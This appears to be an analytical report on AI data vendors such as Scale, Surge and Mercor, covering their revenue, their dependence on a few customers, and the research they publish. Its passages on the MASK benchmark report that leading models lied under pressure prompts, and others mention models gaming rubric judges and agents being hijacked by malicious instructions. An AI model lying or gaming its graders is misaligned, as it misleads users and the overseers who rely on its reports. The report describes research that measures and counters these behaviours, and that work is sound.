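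A teacher model can make the same kind of mistake. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* found that teachers gave harmful answers to some of the training prompts, and that smaller teachers did so more often. It also traced some of the unsafe behaviour that remained after training to the student model's state before training, so better answers from the teacher may not remove all of it.

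Developers therefore need people to check the judge, but a basic check is cheap. For *HRLAIF*, people reviewed 500 of the judge's ratings in each main category. If the judge is right about 80% of the time, a random sample of 500 will usually estimate its accuracy to within four percentage points. At $1 to $10 a rating, the check costs $500 to $5,000 per category.

Such a sample is much less useful for finding rare but serious errors. If a judge approves something dangerous once in every 1,000 comparisons, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no example. Skilled people who look for the judge's weak points would be more likely to find one, so paid red-teaming may last longer than paid routine harmlessness rating. Lee and colleagues also recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, where biased ratings could do the most harm.

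### Forecasts of demand

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, expects developers to need more human data and predicts that getting good data in each field will become the main bottleneck in AI progress. If AI were becoming truly general, Kang told *Feeding the machine* in late 2025, better models would need less human data, and people would eventually drop out of the process. Instead, developers were spending more than ever on datasets for increasingly specific uses. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, similarly says that reinforcement learning has "a limited generalization radius", so developers need separate tests for everything they want to improve.

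Sales in 2026 fit this forecast. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, attribute the growth to AI companies' demand for lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to grade models' answers. But rising sales don't prove that models generalise poorly. A developer might need less data for each skill than before and still spend more because it is adding skills quickly. In that case, demand could fall once developers have covered the most valuable jobs.

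Other forecasts are harder to believe. The head of Turing, another vendor, predicts that annotator will become the world's most common job, with billions of people training and evaluating models. Paying one billion people $5 each for an hour of work a week would cost $260 billion a year, 26 times the usual estimate of the whole market in 2025.

Contractors can fare very differently from what vendors' sales figures suggest. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who joined a Mercor project after losing work to AI. Several hundred people on the project were writing questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. The project stopped two days after Katya started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. Katya had been counting on the money to rent an apartment.

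This is good evidence that the work is insecure, but not that demand is falling. Within days of the rubric project ending, Mercor offered Katya an older kind of work, rating chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Vendors can grow quickly while individual contractors run out of work, because customers start and cancel projects at short notice.

The end of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, covered in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* (October 2026), is a stronger sign that simple crowd labelling is declining. Competition from vendors that screen workers more carefully may have contributed as much as AI did.

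No vendor publishes its sales by type of work, so training methods are the best guide to which other types may be falling. Examples of models using software tools are expensive for people to write, and Lambert reports that models now write most of them. AI feedback is also used in training for coding. When the software company Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 model, it had a model check Composer's attempts against a list of common bugs and insert hints.

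AI could reduce the need for paid experts even in writing rubrics, one of the products behind the recent boom. Lambert reproduces instructions for a model to use an ideal answer to a science question to write 7 to 20 weighted criteria. If the resulting rubric is good enough, the developer no longer has to pay an expert for ten hours of drafting, though it may still need one to supply the ideal answer and check the criteria.

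Kang's argument is strongest for professional skills. A model that has learned tax law still has to learn new rules and new software, and each change can create another order for training data. Good conduct may carry over to new situations more easily. In Kutasov's experiment, training Claude on advice conversations made it behave better as an agent, while training it on examples of an AI resisting temptation took about 28 times as much text to get the same result. If other kinds of good conduct also carry over, developers will need little new alignment data for each profession they add. They would still have to notice when models start working in ways the old data doesn't cover, as Anthropic did when Claude began to use tools.

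## What research the vendors do themselves

Scale has published useful research on how to tell whether a model is honest or dangerous, but safety has made up a much smaller share of its papers since several of its leading safety researchers left in 2025. Surge and Mercor mostly publish tests of professional skill. All three have a commercial reason to publish tests, because a low score gives AI developers a reason to buy more data.

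To count as alignment research, a vendor's work should produce general knowledge about how to align AI systems or check whether they are aligned. It should also be public, so that other researchers can use and criticise it. A vendor that published only what pleased its customers would be a poor guide to whether their models are safe, though good research doesn't have to embarrass anyone.

### MASK, a test for lying

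Scale founded its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL) in 2023. Its first head, Summer Yue, had led safety research on Google's chatbot Bard, according to McKay's *Scale AI Launches New Safety Lab to Advance AI Evaluations*. The lab's strongest alignment paper is probably the one on MASK, a benchmark it built with the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made so that someone will accept it as true. A model that repeats a false belief is therefore inaccurate but honest. This definition corrects a flaw in most earlier honesty tests, which check whether a model's answers are true and so let a model score higher just by knowing more.

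Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a fact that anyone can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a "pressure prompt", which puts it in a realistic situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement. It also answers a neutral question about the same fact three times. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, it answers two indirect questions as well.
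2. A second model reads all the answers and records what each one claims. If the neutral answers contradict each other, the example counts as "no belief".
3. A program compares the claim made under pressure with the belief. If they differ, the model has lied.

MASK records a lie if a model says 11.4% each time someone asks it plainly but puts 4% in the press statement. If the model had said 8% every time, that would count as an honest mistake. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses MASK to test a way of making models more honest, lists six kinds of pressure, including asking a model to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics or continue a draft that already contains false claims.

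Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. These are the lying rates for ten of them:

| Model | Developer | Examples on which it lied |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | xAI | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 53.5% |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 48.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 44.5% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | OpenAI | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 42.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 33.4% |
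| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 26.6% |

A model can have a low lying rate without usually telling the truth. None of the leading models was openly honest on more than 46% of examples, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or shown no steady belief on at least 27%. The honesty score is one minus the lying rate, so a model that refused every pressure prompt would score 100%.

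The main result is that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 87.3%) but tended to score lower on honesty (−59.9%). Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, because smaller models contradict themselves more often and MASK never counts a model as lying if it has no steady belief. Even so, the data give no reason to expect larger models to become honest without further work. The vendors therefore have a strong case on honesty, as they do on flattery.

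Ren and colleagues checked the automatic scoring by hand on 150 examples and agreed with it 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the pressured situation, whether it had just lied, and its answers matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases. This much error could explain the gap between Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not the much larger gap between either of them and Grok 2.

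Two simple remedies helped a little. Telling two small Llama 2 models to be honest raised their honesty scores by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points. Training their internal activity to resemble that of a model prompted to be honest raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Neither remedy requires a vendor's data, so the paper did little to promote the sale of such data.

MASK also shows what a vendor's workforce can add to research. The team tried to generate pressure prompts automatically, but the results were poor and too similar, so people wrote the prompts instead. Contributors had to pass a quiz and could submit only three tasks before someone reviewed their work. Independent auditors then checked a tenth of the finished tasks, aiming for an error rate below 5%. The idea for MASK may have come mainly from the nonprofit, which employed nine of the 16 authors, including three of the four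 lead authors. Scale employed the other seven.

Scale put its name to the paper even though the results could have embarrassed its customers. According to *Feeding the machine*, Scale's interim chief executive said in September 2025 that the company was working with Google, OpenAI and xAI. All three have models in the upper half of the table.

### Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index

Scale's best-known project with the Center for AI Safety is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions they published in January 2025. It is public, and developers often report their scores on it when they release a model. But it measures knowledge and reasoning, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a model is safer.

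*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) also measures capability, though its results matter for policy. It tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as product designs, animations and data analyses, that professionals had already completed. The professionals took an average of 28.9 hours and charged an average of $633 for each project. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's.

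In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the index's projects, or about six of the 230 that it keeps secret for scoring. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or 95 projects. A government preparing for job losses would want to know about this rise, but it doesn't show whether the agents can be trusted.

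Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project and found them often inadequate, because work could meet every criterion and still fall short of a professional standard. This finding is awkward for Scale, which sells rubrics. The team used overall human judgement instead and reports that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. That figure is limited evidence of reliability, since two evaluators who rejected every project would have agreed 100% of the time and been wrong about very few.

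### Scale's safety researchers after the Meta deal

When Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, it also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. In August, Business Insider's *Meta raids Google DeepMind and Scale AI for its all-star superintelligence team* (2025) reported that Meta had hired heavily from Scale for its safety and evaluations team, and mentioned at least six people.

Footnotes in Scale's papers suggest that the losses were larger. The Remote Labor Index paper marks 10 of its 26 Scale contributors, including Wang and Yue, as having done the work "while at Scale AI". A November 2025 paper on testing biological models marks six of its seven Scale authors the same way. Two of those six also belonged to universities and may have been at Scale only on placements. The footnotes don't show where people went, so some may have left for companies other than Meta.

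The departures coincided with a change in what Scale published. Scale Labs' *Papers* lists 34 papers from March 2025 to February 2026. Sorted by title, they divide like this:

| Period | Safety | Capability measurement | Training and data methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to August 2025 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| September 2025 to February 2026 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 19 |
| Whole year | 11 | 14 | 9 | 34 |

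The share of papers on safety fell from about half to about a sixth. Yue and two colleagues, Julian Michael and Zifan Wang, had left by November 2025, and eight of the year's 11 safety papers had at least one of the three as an author. Research takes months to publish, so some of the summer's papers must describe work done before the deal. The fall in new safety research may therefore have come earlier than the publication dates suggest.

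Sorting by title involves some judgement. A test of agents that must notice when their instructions are incomplete could count as safety, but this table puts it under capability. Scale's own labels are not much help, because 26 of the 34 papers are labelled "Safety, Evaluation and Alignment". Those 26 include tests of tutoring and spoken conversation, but not a paper on getting models to admit to reward hacking. This resembles the blurring that *Safetywashing* criticised, although the label also mentions evaluation, so it isn't strictly wrong for a tutoring test.

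Scale's contribution also varies from paper to paper. One of the 11 safety papers, on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, has 41 authors from across the field, of whom only Michael was from Scale.

In March 2026 Scale extended SEAL's work into a larger research division called Scale Labs. *Introducing Scale Labs*, by Scale's head of research, Bing Liu (2026), lists five research areas, one of which is AI risk and oversight. It gives four examples of recent work, all about how well agents carry out software and office tasks or how to grade and improve the agents.

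Later papers continue the trend. Scale Labs listed six papers from April and May 2026 and another six from June to September. Two of the 12 are clearly about safety. One found that agents become easier to hijack with malicious instructions when they ask users to clarify a task, and the other studied reward hacking in training with rubrics. Scale Labs published 27 blog posts from January through October 2026 and tagged three of them "Safety & Oversight".

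Scale still does safety research, though, and some of its recent findings are uncomfortable for developers. In April 2026 it reported on a biosecurity study with SecureBio, a nonprofit. People without biological training who used language models outperformed trained biologists, and the models' safeguards "barely slowed them down". In October Scale published DistressBench, which uses 718 conversations written by clinicians to test how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. It has also advertised for researchers to join a new team that studies AI risk for policymakers (Scale AI's *Research Scientist, Frontier Risk Evaluations*).

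### Surge's work for OpenAI and Redwood

Surge's two best-known early research projects belonged to its customers. OpenAI published one of them, GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, in 2021. It hired freelancers through Upwork to write the first thousand problems, then used Surge to collect more. GSM8K became one of the most widely used tests of reasoning, but it measures capability rather than alignment, and OpenAI's researchers designed the project.

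GSM8K also led to an unusual case of one vendor checking data that another had helped to make. Some developers had advertised high scores on GSM8K, and in 2024 a Scale team wrote a new set of similar problems to find out whether models had memorised the originals. Several models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had.

Surge's work for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, was much closer to alignment. Redwood wanted a filter that would almost never let a story-writing model describe someone getting hurt. Surge's workers labelled passages and looked for violent ones that the filter missed, which Redwood then used to retrain it. Redwood published its method and results in 2022, so the project produced general knowledge about making a system more reliable. Redwood did the alignment research, and Surge supplied skilled labour for it.

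### Surge's own benchmarks

Surge now publishes benchmarks under its own name, and most test professional skill. Plushcap, an index of company blogs, lists four published between February and April 2026. Hemingway-bench ranks models by writing quality, using more than 5,000 blind comparisons by experts. Riemann-bench contains research-level mathematics from professors and Olympiad medallists. The other two are CoreCraft, the simulated customer-support department, and GDP.pdf, which tests whether models can understand complicated documents.

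These tests can become easy quickly. Surge AI introduced *Riemann-bench* that March as "moonshot mathematics", and the benchmark's page lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 74.4%. By November, Surge was also ranking models on an index of everyday professional work, where Google's Gemini 4 Neon had overtaken Claude.

Two of Surge's releases can reasonably be considered alignment research. HANDBOOK.md tests whether agents obey company rules, and the Antidote leaderboard penalises flattery and false citations. Both could embarrass Surge's customers, though a vendor can more easily publish poor scores shared by every developer, as on HANDBOOK.md, than a poor score for its largest customer alone.

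AdvancedIF, from December 2025, tests whether models follow complicated instructions, which counts as alignment only if the term includes ordinary helpfulness. Surge made the test with the superintelligence lab at Meta, which buys training data. Sacra reports that leading models failed 22–30% of the time, and that training with human-written rubrics improved performance by 13%. Surge and Meta thus identified a weakness and recommended a product that Surge sells.

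Surge has also published evidence that its data works. It trained a coding model on tasks built by experts, rewarding the model only when it solved the problem without breaking anything that already worked. After one pass through the tasks, the model's score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on Scale's SWE-Bench Pro and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. This is useful knowledge about training, and other vendors seldom publish before-and-after results. Surge could run the same kind of experiment to test whether its data makes models more honest.

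### Mercor's APEX benchmarks

Mercor publishes research mainly through its APEX benchmarks, which now include versions for accounting and software engineering. They are public enough for outsiders to compare models, and a poor score could embarrass a developer. None mainly tests whether a model is honest or stays within limits, although the agents version counted unauthorised deletions.

Mercor is also building a research team. Foody says its subjects are evaluation and post-training, and that part of the money Mercor raised in November 2026 will fund more of this research. A team that studies post-training could discover something about alignment even if safety isn't its subject, because it would probably encounter reward hacking.

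The three vendors' recent work divides as follows. Scale's row covers a full year of papers. The others cover their main named releases, so they are rougher:

| Vendor | What the row counts | Safety | Capability measurement | Training and data methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 34 papers, March 2025 to February 2026 | 11 | 14 | 9 |
| Surge | 10 benchmarks and studies, December 2025 to December 2026 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
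| Mercor | 4 APEX benchmarks | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Surge's six capability tests are AdvancedIF, Hemingway-bench, Riemann-bench, GDP.pdf, its spreadsheet counterpart GDP.xlsx, and DAYJOB, a series on accounting, law and tax. Counting AdvancedIF as alignment would raise Surge's safety total to three, but capability would still be the largest group for every vendor.

### Tests that help to sell data

Liu has been open about why Scale publishes evaluations. By his account, reported in *Feeding the machine*, developers use Scale's tests to find out where their models lack data and then, ideally, buy that data from Scale. In April 2025 Scale released Scale Evaluation, a product for this purpose that tests a customer's model and flags where more training data would improve it.

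Other vendors do much the same. Surge AI offers to find out why a company's agent is underperforming and fix it, possibly with new data or a custom training programme. Turing built a simulated mattress company with more than 1,100 files and over 500 tasks, published 40 of them as a benchmark called CEO Bench, and invited readers to request samples. The research menu on Mercor's website lists "off-the-shelf data" next to the APEX leaderboards.

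This motive is more likely to affect which subjects vendors test than whether the tests are accurate. A developer would soon notice if a benchmark reported weaknesses that its model didn't have, and would have no reason to buy data to fix them. A test of tax work can lead to an order for thousands of tax tasks, while a test that shows a model lying leads to an order only if the developer is willing to pay for data that trains honesty. If safe behaviour is as small a part of developers' data budgets as it appears to be, vendors have little commercial reason to test for it.

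The motive could also affect which conclusions a vendor publishes. According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model learns nearly everything it knows in the first stage of training, and post-training only teaches it how to present that knowledge. If that were true, developers would need few examples from vendors. Scale AI says its researchers refuted the hypothesis by showing that performance in areas such as mathematics and coding keeps improving with more training examples. They may well be right, but Scale would have been much less eager to publish the opposite result.

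Scale sometimes publishes results that reflect badly on its own products. In September 2026 its researchers reported that a model trained with rubrics can learn to game them, raising the judge's scores while the quality of the work declines. They also published a fix that takes one line of code and needs almost no extra resources. More reliable rubrics would benefit Scale and every competitor that sells them.

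It is also hard for a company to rank its customers impartially. In December 2025 Scale announced its first "Models of the Year" awards and sent the winning developers trophies. Heath (2025), in *Scale wants to make the Oscars for AI*, reports that Scale was considering a ceremony with a live audience. The awards drew on a year of real evaluations, and nothing suggests that Scale rigged them, but people in most industries would question a safety inspector that gave prizes to the companies it inspects.

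### What public tests are worth

Whatever the motive, these tests benefit outsiders, who would otherwise have to rely more on developers' own accounts of what their models can do. Scale AI says SEAL introduced 15 benchmarks in 2025 and published more than 450 evaluations of over 50 models. OpenAI now recommends SWE-Bench Pro in place of an older coding test. According to Scale AI's *Introducing WMDP*, tests for knowledge that could help someone build a biological, chemical or cyber weapon were limited and mostly manual before Scale and the Center for AI Safety released WMDP in 2024.

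Outsiders can't fully check many of these tests, because vendors keep part of the material secret. The withheld share is a third of the examples in MASK, 96% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index and about 92% of the tasks in CEO Bench. Vendors have a good reason for this, since developers could otherwise train on the answers. But a vendor may also be selling training data on the same subject to the companies it tests, and outsiders have to trust it to keep the secret questions out of that data.

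The donors who fund AI safety could have paid for both MASK and the Remote Labor Index, which weakens the argument that nobody else would fund such tests. If writing and reviewing each of MASK's 1,500 examples took three hours at $45 an hour, the full set would have cost about $200,000. The Remote Labor Index team bought 550 samples of freelancers' past work at an average of $41, or about $22,600 in total, though evaluating the agents' work must have cost more.

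A nonprofit would struggle to copy a vendor's workforce of trained contributors, reviewers and auditors who can start on a new project within weeks. That may be why so much of Scale's best safety research has come from partnerships. The Center for AI Safety and SecureBio don't sell training data, so they can propose a test without considering whether it will lead to an order.

Vendors could also do research that nobody else can, because they know which annotators worked on a task, how long each one took and where they disagreed. With those records, a vendor could measure how often hurried annotators approve convincing errors, or how many secretly use AI. None of Scale's 34 titles describes such a study. It would be valuable to anyone who trains models on human judgement, but the vendor is the company most likely to be embarrassed by the results.

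## What dependence on a few developers does to the vendors

A vendor that depends on a few developers risks a large part of its income if it refuses an order from one of them or publicly embarrasses one. Strong demand has helped Scale and Mercor survive losing large customers, but Appen, an older vendor, lost nearly all its market value. The developers that left Scale and Mercor wanted secrecy or more specialised data, and their stated reasons had little to do with making models safe.

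### How concentrated the business is

Companies that make foundation (general-purpose) models accounted for about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $559 million of $614 million, according to documents The Information saw. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with two newer developers, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

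The 91% is the combined share of Mercor's revenue from one type of customer, with no breakdown by company. If the five named companies supplied it equally, each would account for about 18% of Mercor's revenue. The three older developers probably each account for more than that and the two newer ones for less.

Google was Scale's largest customer in 2024 and provided $150 million of its $870 million revenue, or 17%. Verdict, a business news site, takes these figures from a Reuters report. Scale also worked for carmakers and the US government, so it was probably less dependent on AI developers than Mercor is now.

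Any figure for Surge is an estimate. Its revenue grew because OpenAI and its competitors wanted ratings for chatbots, so a few developers probably account for most of it. If five customers supplied 80% of the $1.2 billion that analysts estimate for 2024, they would have spent an average of $192 million each. The 80% is Appen's figure, and Surge's share could be higher or lower.

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, has compared his company to the chip designer Nvidia, which gets 61% of its revenue from four customers, according to *Feeding the machine*. But a developer would struggle to find chips equivalent to Nvidia's, and a data company is much easier to start than a chip designer. Even Uber has bought a labelling startup and is building a platform on which drivers can annotate data between trips.

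### Appen's five customers

Appen earned 80% of its revenue from Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon. Its market value fell by about 97% between August 2020 and late 2025. *Feeding the machine* describes losing even one of these customers as a threat to Appen's survival.

Suppose, for example, that a vendor has revenue of $100 million, pays $67 million to contractors and spends $25 million on staff, offices and software, leaving a profit of $8 million. If a customer that supplies 16% of revenue leaves, the vendor can stop paying the contractors who did that work, but it also loses the remaining $5.3 million, which went toward its other costs and profit. Its profit falls by two-thirds, to $2.7 million. If a second customer of the same size leaves, the vendor makes a loss.

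Appen's dependence on a few customers may not be the only cause of its fall. Market value reflects what investors expect, so it can fall much faster than sales. Training methods also changed greatly between 2020 and 2025, and even a vendor with hundreds of small customers could have suffered if they had all stopped wanting its product. Palazzolo reports in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that Appen has since found customers among Chinese model builders.

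### Scale after Meta's investment

Google had planned to spend $200 million with Scale in 2025. That June, Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion. Within days, Reuters reported that Google intended to leave and was already discussing the work with Scale's competitors. Microsoft and xAI were considering leaving too.

These developers feared that Meta would learn what they were doing. An order for training data can reveal a lot even if nobody leaks the data itself. A developer that asks for 10,000 rubrics on tax law has probably found that its model is bad at tax law and has decided to fix it.

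OpenAI gave different reasons. Its finance chief first said that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, because "we don't want to ice the ecosystem". About a week later, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale and said the process had begun before Meta's investment (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Over the previous six to 12 months, OpenAI had concluded that Scale could not supply the expertise it needed for reasoning models and agents. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had cut back its work with Scale months earlier, which supports this explanation, although a company might well prefer it to admitting that it distrusted a supplier.

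Scale laid off staff in July. In September, its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said the company was working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI and had grown every month since the deal (Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege*). Scale's business could still have fallen sharply in June, before that growth began, and developers that still buy from it may be buying much less than before.

The annual figures suggest a partial recovery. Scale told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion (*Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal*, 2026), at most 15% more than in 2024. Droege had said the newer applications business was bringing in $200–300 million. If that was the applications revenue for the whole year, the data business brought in $700–800 million. The data business may therefore have shrunk while Scale as a whole grew, and some of its remaining revenue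 may have come from Meta.

### Mercor after the breach

In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that Mercor used. The attack may have exposed developers' training methods as well as personal data, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). It led to investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic, and to a class action covering more than 40,000 people.

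After a data breach, Meta suspended all its work with Mercor indefinitely, and other large developers began to reconsider theirs (WIRED, *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach*, 2026). OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated (Benzinga, *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*). Meta's suspension was still in force in late July, according to 茄子.

Mercor's sales kept rising despite the breach (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). By July, Mercor was telling investors that it had an offer at the $20 billion valuation it would announce in November (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Mercor has not disclosed how much Meta had been spending, so the customer it lost may have been a major one or a fairly small one.

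Mercor's other customers also had reason to be angry about the breach, and Mercor could have fared much worse if OpenAI and Anthropic had left as well. Their decision to stay is some indication of how much they needed Mercor's work.

### Why developers can leave so quickly

Every large developer buys from several vendors. Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, by OpenAI's account, so OpenAI could drop it without stopping training. Scale's competitors were also ready to take the work. Demand for Handshake's services tripled overnight after Meta invested in Scale. Demand also jumped at Turing and at Labelbox, which had recently added a service supplying expert annotators.

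Developers also leave if they think a vendor can't keep secrets. After Meta invested in Scale, *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, a blog essay, argued that neutrality had become part of what vendors sell. A vendor can lose its neutrality without doing worse work. Scale's annotators were as skilled after the investment as before, but some customers no longer wanted the company to see their orders.

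A developer can also do the work itself. Anthropic recruited its own crowdworkers for its early experiments, and some developers now build environments in-house. The possible saving depends on the vendor's margin. If a developer spends $200 million a year through a vendor with Mercor's 33% gross margin, the vendor keeps $66 million for its services and profit. Hiring the same experts directly would save money only if the developer could recruit, test and manage them for less than that.

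Mercor forecasts a 56% margin for 2030. At that margin, it would keep $112 million of the same $200 million, which would give the developer a much stronger reason to build its own team.

Some companies get useful data from their own products. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has pointed out that its users produce the kind of data that developers pay vendors for. In late 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI and xAI were interested in buying Cursor.

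Changes in training methods can make a vendor's whole workforce less useful, as OpenAI's move to reasoning models did to Scale's. Mercor has tried to stay ahead of such changes by buying Deeptune, which builds environments. It has also started looking for startups that have failed or been sold so that it can buy their code, Slack messages, emails, documents and video meetings, with offers of up to hundreds of thousands of dollars (财闻 (2026), in *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据*). These records already exist, so nobody has to pay experts by the hour to produce them, and a vendor that sold only experts' time could lose orders to this kind of product.

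### What gives vendors some power

Observers disagree about how much developers need the vendors. The headline of *揭秘Mercor*, a Chinese profile (周一笑, 2026), describes Mercor as a contractor that could take OpenAI and Anthropic by the throat. Palazzolo calls data vendors important but "not absolutely crucial", because their customers have cut spending before.

Vendors' best source of bargaining power is how quickly they can supply skilled workers. Even Scale, which managed hundreds of thousands of workers, turned to Mercor when it suddenly needed software engineers. Mercor now claims to have more than five million experts in its network. A developer could eventually find its own tax lawyers and cardiologists, but a delay of a few months could leave it behind its competitors.

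At times, vendors have also had more orders than they could fill, as Handshake did in late 2025, when its AI business grew from three to 150 employees in five months. A vendor in that position can turn down an unattractive order and take another instead, but only while demand stays high.

This power may belong more to the experts than to the vendors. Most of the experts are contractors, and a mathematician who is unhappy with one vendor can often sign up with another. A vendor does control the system for finding, testing and supervising these people. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures told Riley that Mercor had built "something hard to replicate", but Sapphire had just invested in Mercor, which gave him a reason to think so.

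### Refusing an order or criticising a buyer

Refusing one order would cost a large vendor very little. A contract for environments might be worth $1 million a quarter, and Mercor was taking in about $500 million a quarter by June 2026. The greater danger is that the customer would take its other orders elsewhere. A customer that supplied 18% of Mercor's revenue at the June rate would bring in about $360 million a year, or $120 million after direct costs.

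Refusing to supply data to a developer is riskier for a small vendor. Halluminate has four leading American developers as customers, so losing one could cost it about a quarter of its sales. Unless other vendors also refused, the developer could probably get the data from them.

Surge looks better placed than most to refuse. It is profitable, and Edwin Chen owned about 75% of it in late 2025, according to Forbes figures that *Feeding the machine* cites. Chen could accept lower sales without persuading many other shareholders. Mercor has just raised money on the promise of rapid growth, so its managers would find lower sales harder to justify.

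Mercor once dropped a customer, Scale, when Foody bypassed it to sell directly to developers. This shows that a vendor can leave a buyer, at least when it has better ones available. But the dispute was over engineers' missed pay, and Mercor became much richer by leaving. It would be harder for a vendor to refuse profitable work on the grounds that it would make a model less safe.

Scale's MASK benchmark reported high rates of lying for models from three of Scale's customers, all of which were still working with the company six months later. This is good evidence that developers will tolerate a poor result, particularly when their competitors get one too, but weaker evidence that they would tolerate a vendor revealing what they had ordered. If a developer asked for ratings that rewarded flattery, the vendor would probably have to break a promise of secrecy to warn the public.

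Vendors are most likely to secure safety standards that their customers also want. A vendor could refuse to deliver an environment until someone had spent a week looking for loopholes, and many developers would welcome this because reward hacking wastes their computing time. It would be harder for a vendor to find out how a developer used the data, or to get results published on whether the data made the model more honest, because the developer would give up some secrecy and might gain nothing in return.

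Several vendors could adopt the same standard so that a developer couldn't avoid it by switching between them. This would first require better relations among the vendors. Chen calls most competitors "body shops", Foody dismisses Surge and Scale as old-fashioned crowdsourcers, and Scale has sued Mercor over an employee who allegedly took clients with them.

### Banks, other businesses and governments

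Mercor told investors that AI startups and large companies outside the AI industry will bring it more revenue than foundation model makers by 2028. It expects model makers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Its fundraising documents list the financial companies Citi, Ramp and Blue Owl as customers.

The plan relies on open models, which anyone can download and train further. Foody argues that a business can adapt one of these with a fraction of the resources a leading developer needs. Mercor first builds a private test from the customer's own work, then uses it to decide what further training would help. Mercor's other chief executive, Adarsh Hiremath, told Riley that a model can do well on a public benchmark and still fail on a company's "systems, policies and edge cases".

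Mercor has some evidence that this works. In September 2026 it reported training Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists. Its first-attempt success rate on a separate test rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). The trained model still failed nearly three-quarters of the tasks, so many businesses would want more improvement before relying on it.

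The revenue forecast is very ambitious. If model makers supplied 91% of the $2 billion run rate in June 2026, as they did over the half-year, other customers were paying about $180 million a year. The table shows how much they would have to pay in 2030 for model makers' share to fall to a third:

| Model makers' annual spending with Mercor in 2030 | Spending needed from other customers | Increase from $180 million |
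|---|---|---|
| $0.9 billion (half the June 2026 rate) | $1.8 billion | 10 times |
| $1.8 billion (no change) | $3.6 billion | 20 times |
| $3.6 billion (double) | $7.3 billion | 40 times |

In the middle case, sales to other customers would have to more than double every year for four years. Mercor has grown faster than that, but it did so by selling very large orders to a few buyers. At the usual $200 to $2,000 per task, the 1,928 tasks for Qwen would cost a customer about $400,000 to $3.9 million. If a typical business spent $2 million a year, Mercor would need about 1,800 such customers.

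The first row of the table also shows that a falling share isn't necessarily good news. Model makers' share would fall fastest if they stopped buying, which would make Mercor look more diversified even though it had lost its best customers.

Scale has gone further in this direction. Under Droege, it shifted investment from data towards AI applications for government agencies and companies such as Ernst & Young, Paramount and Cisco. In 2025 it won a $99 million deal with the US Army and another with the Defense Department worth up to $100 million. Even if the Defense Department spends the full amount, the two deals together are worth slightly less than Google had planned to spend with Scale that year.

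### Sales to Chinese developers

China's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes estimate that EconoTimes reports. Two entrepreneurs told Forbes that they had heard the figure from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, so it is third-hand. If it is right, each developer spends about $83 million on average, enough to make some of them important customers.

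In November 2026, ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, named nine vendors, including Mercor, Surge and Turing, in connection with such work. The evidence varied by company. ChinaTalk said data it had reviewed indicated that Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba.

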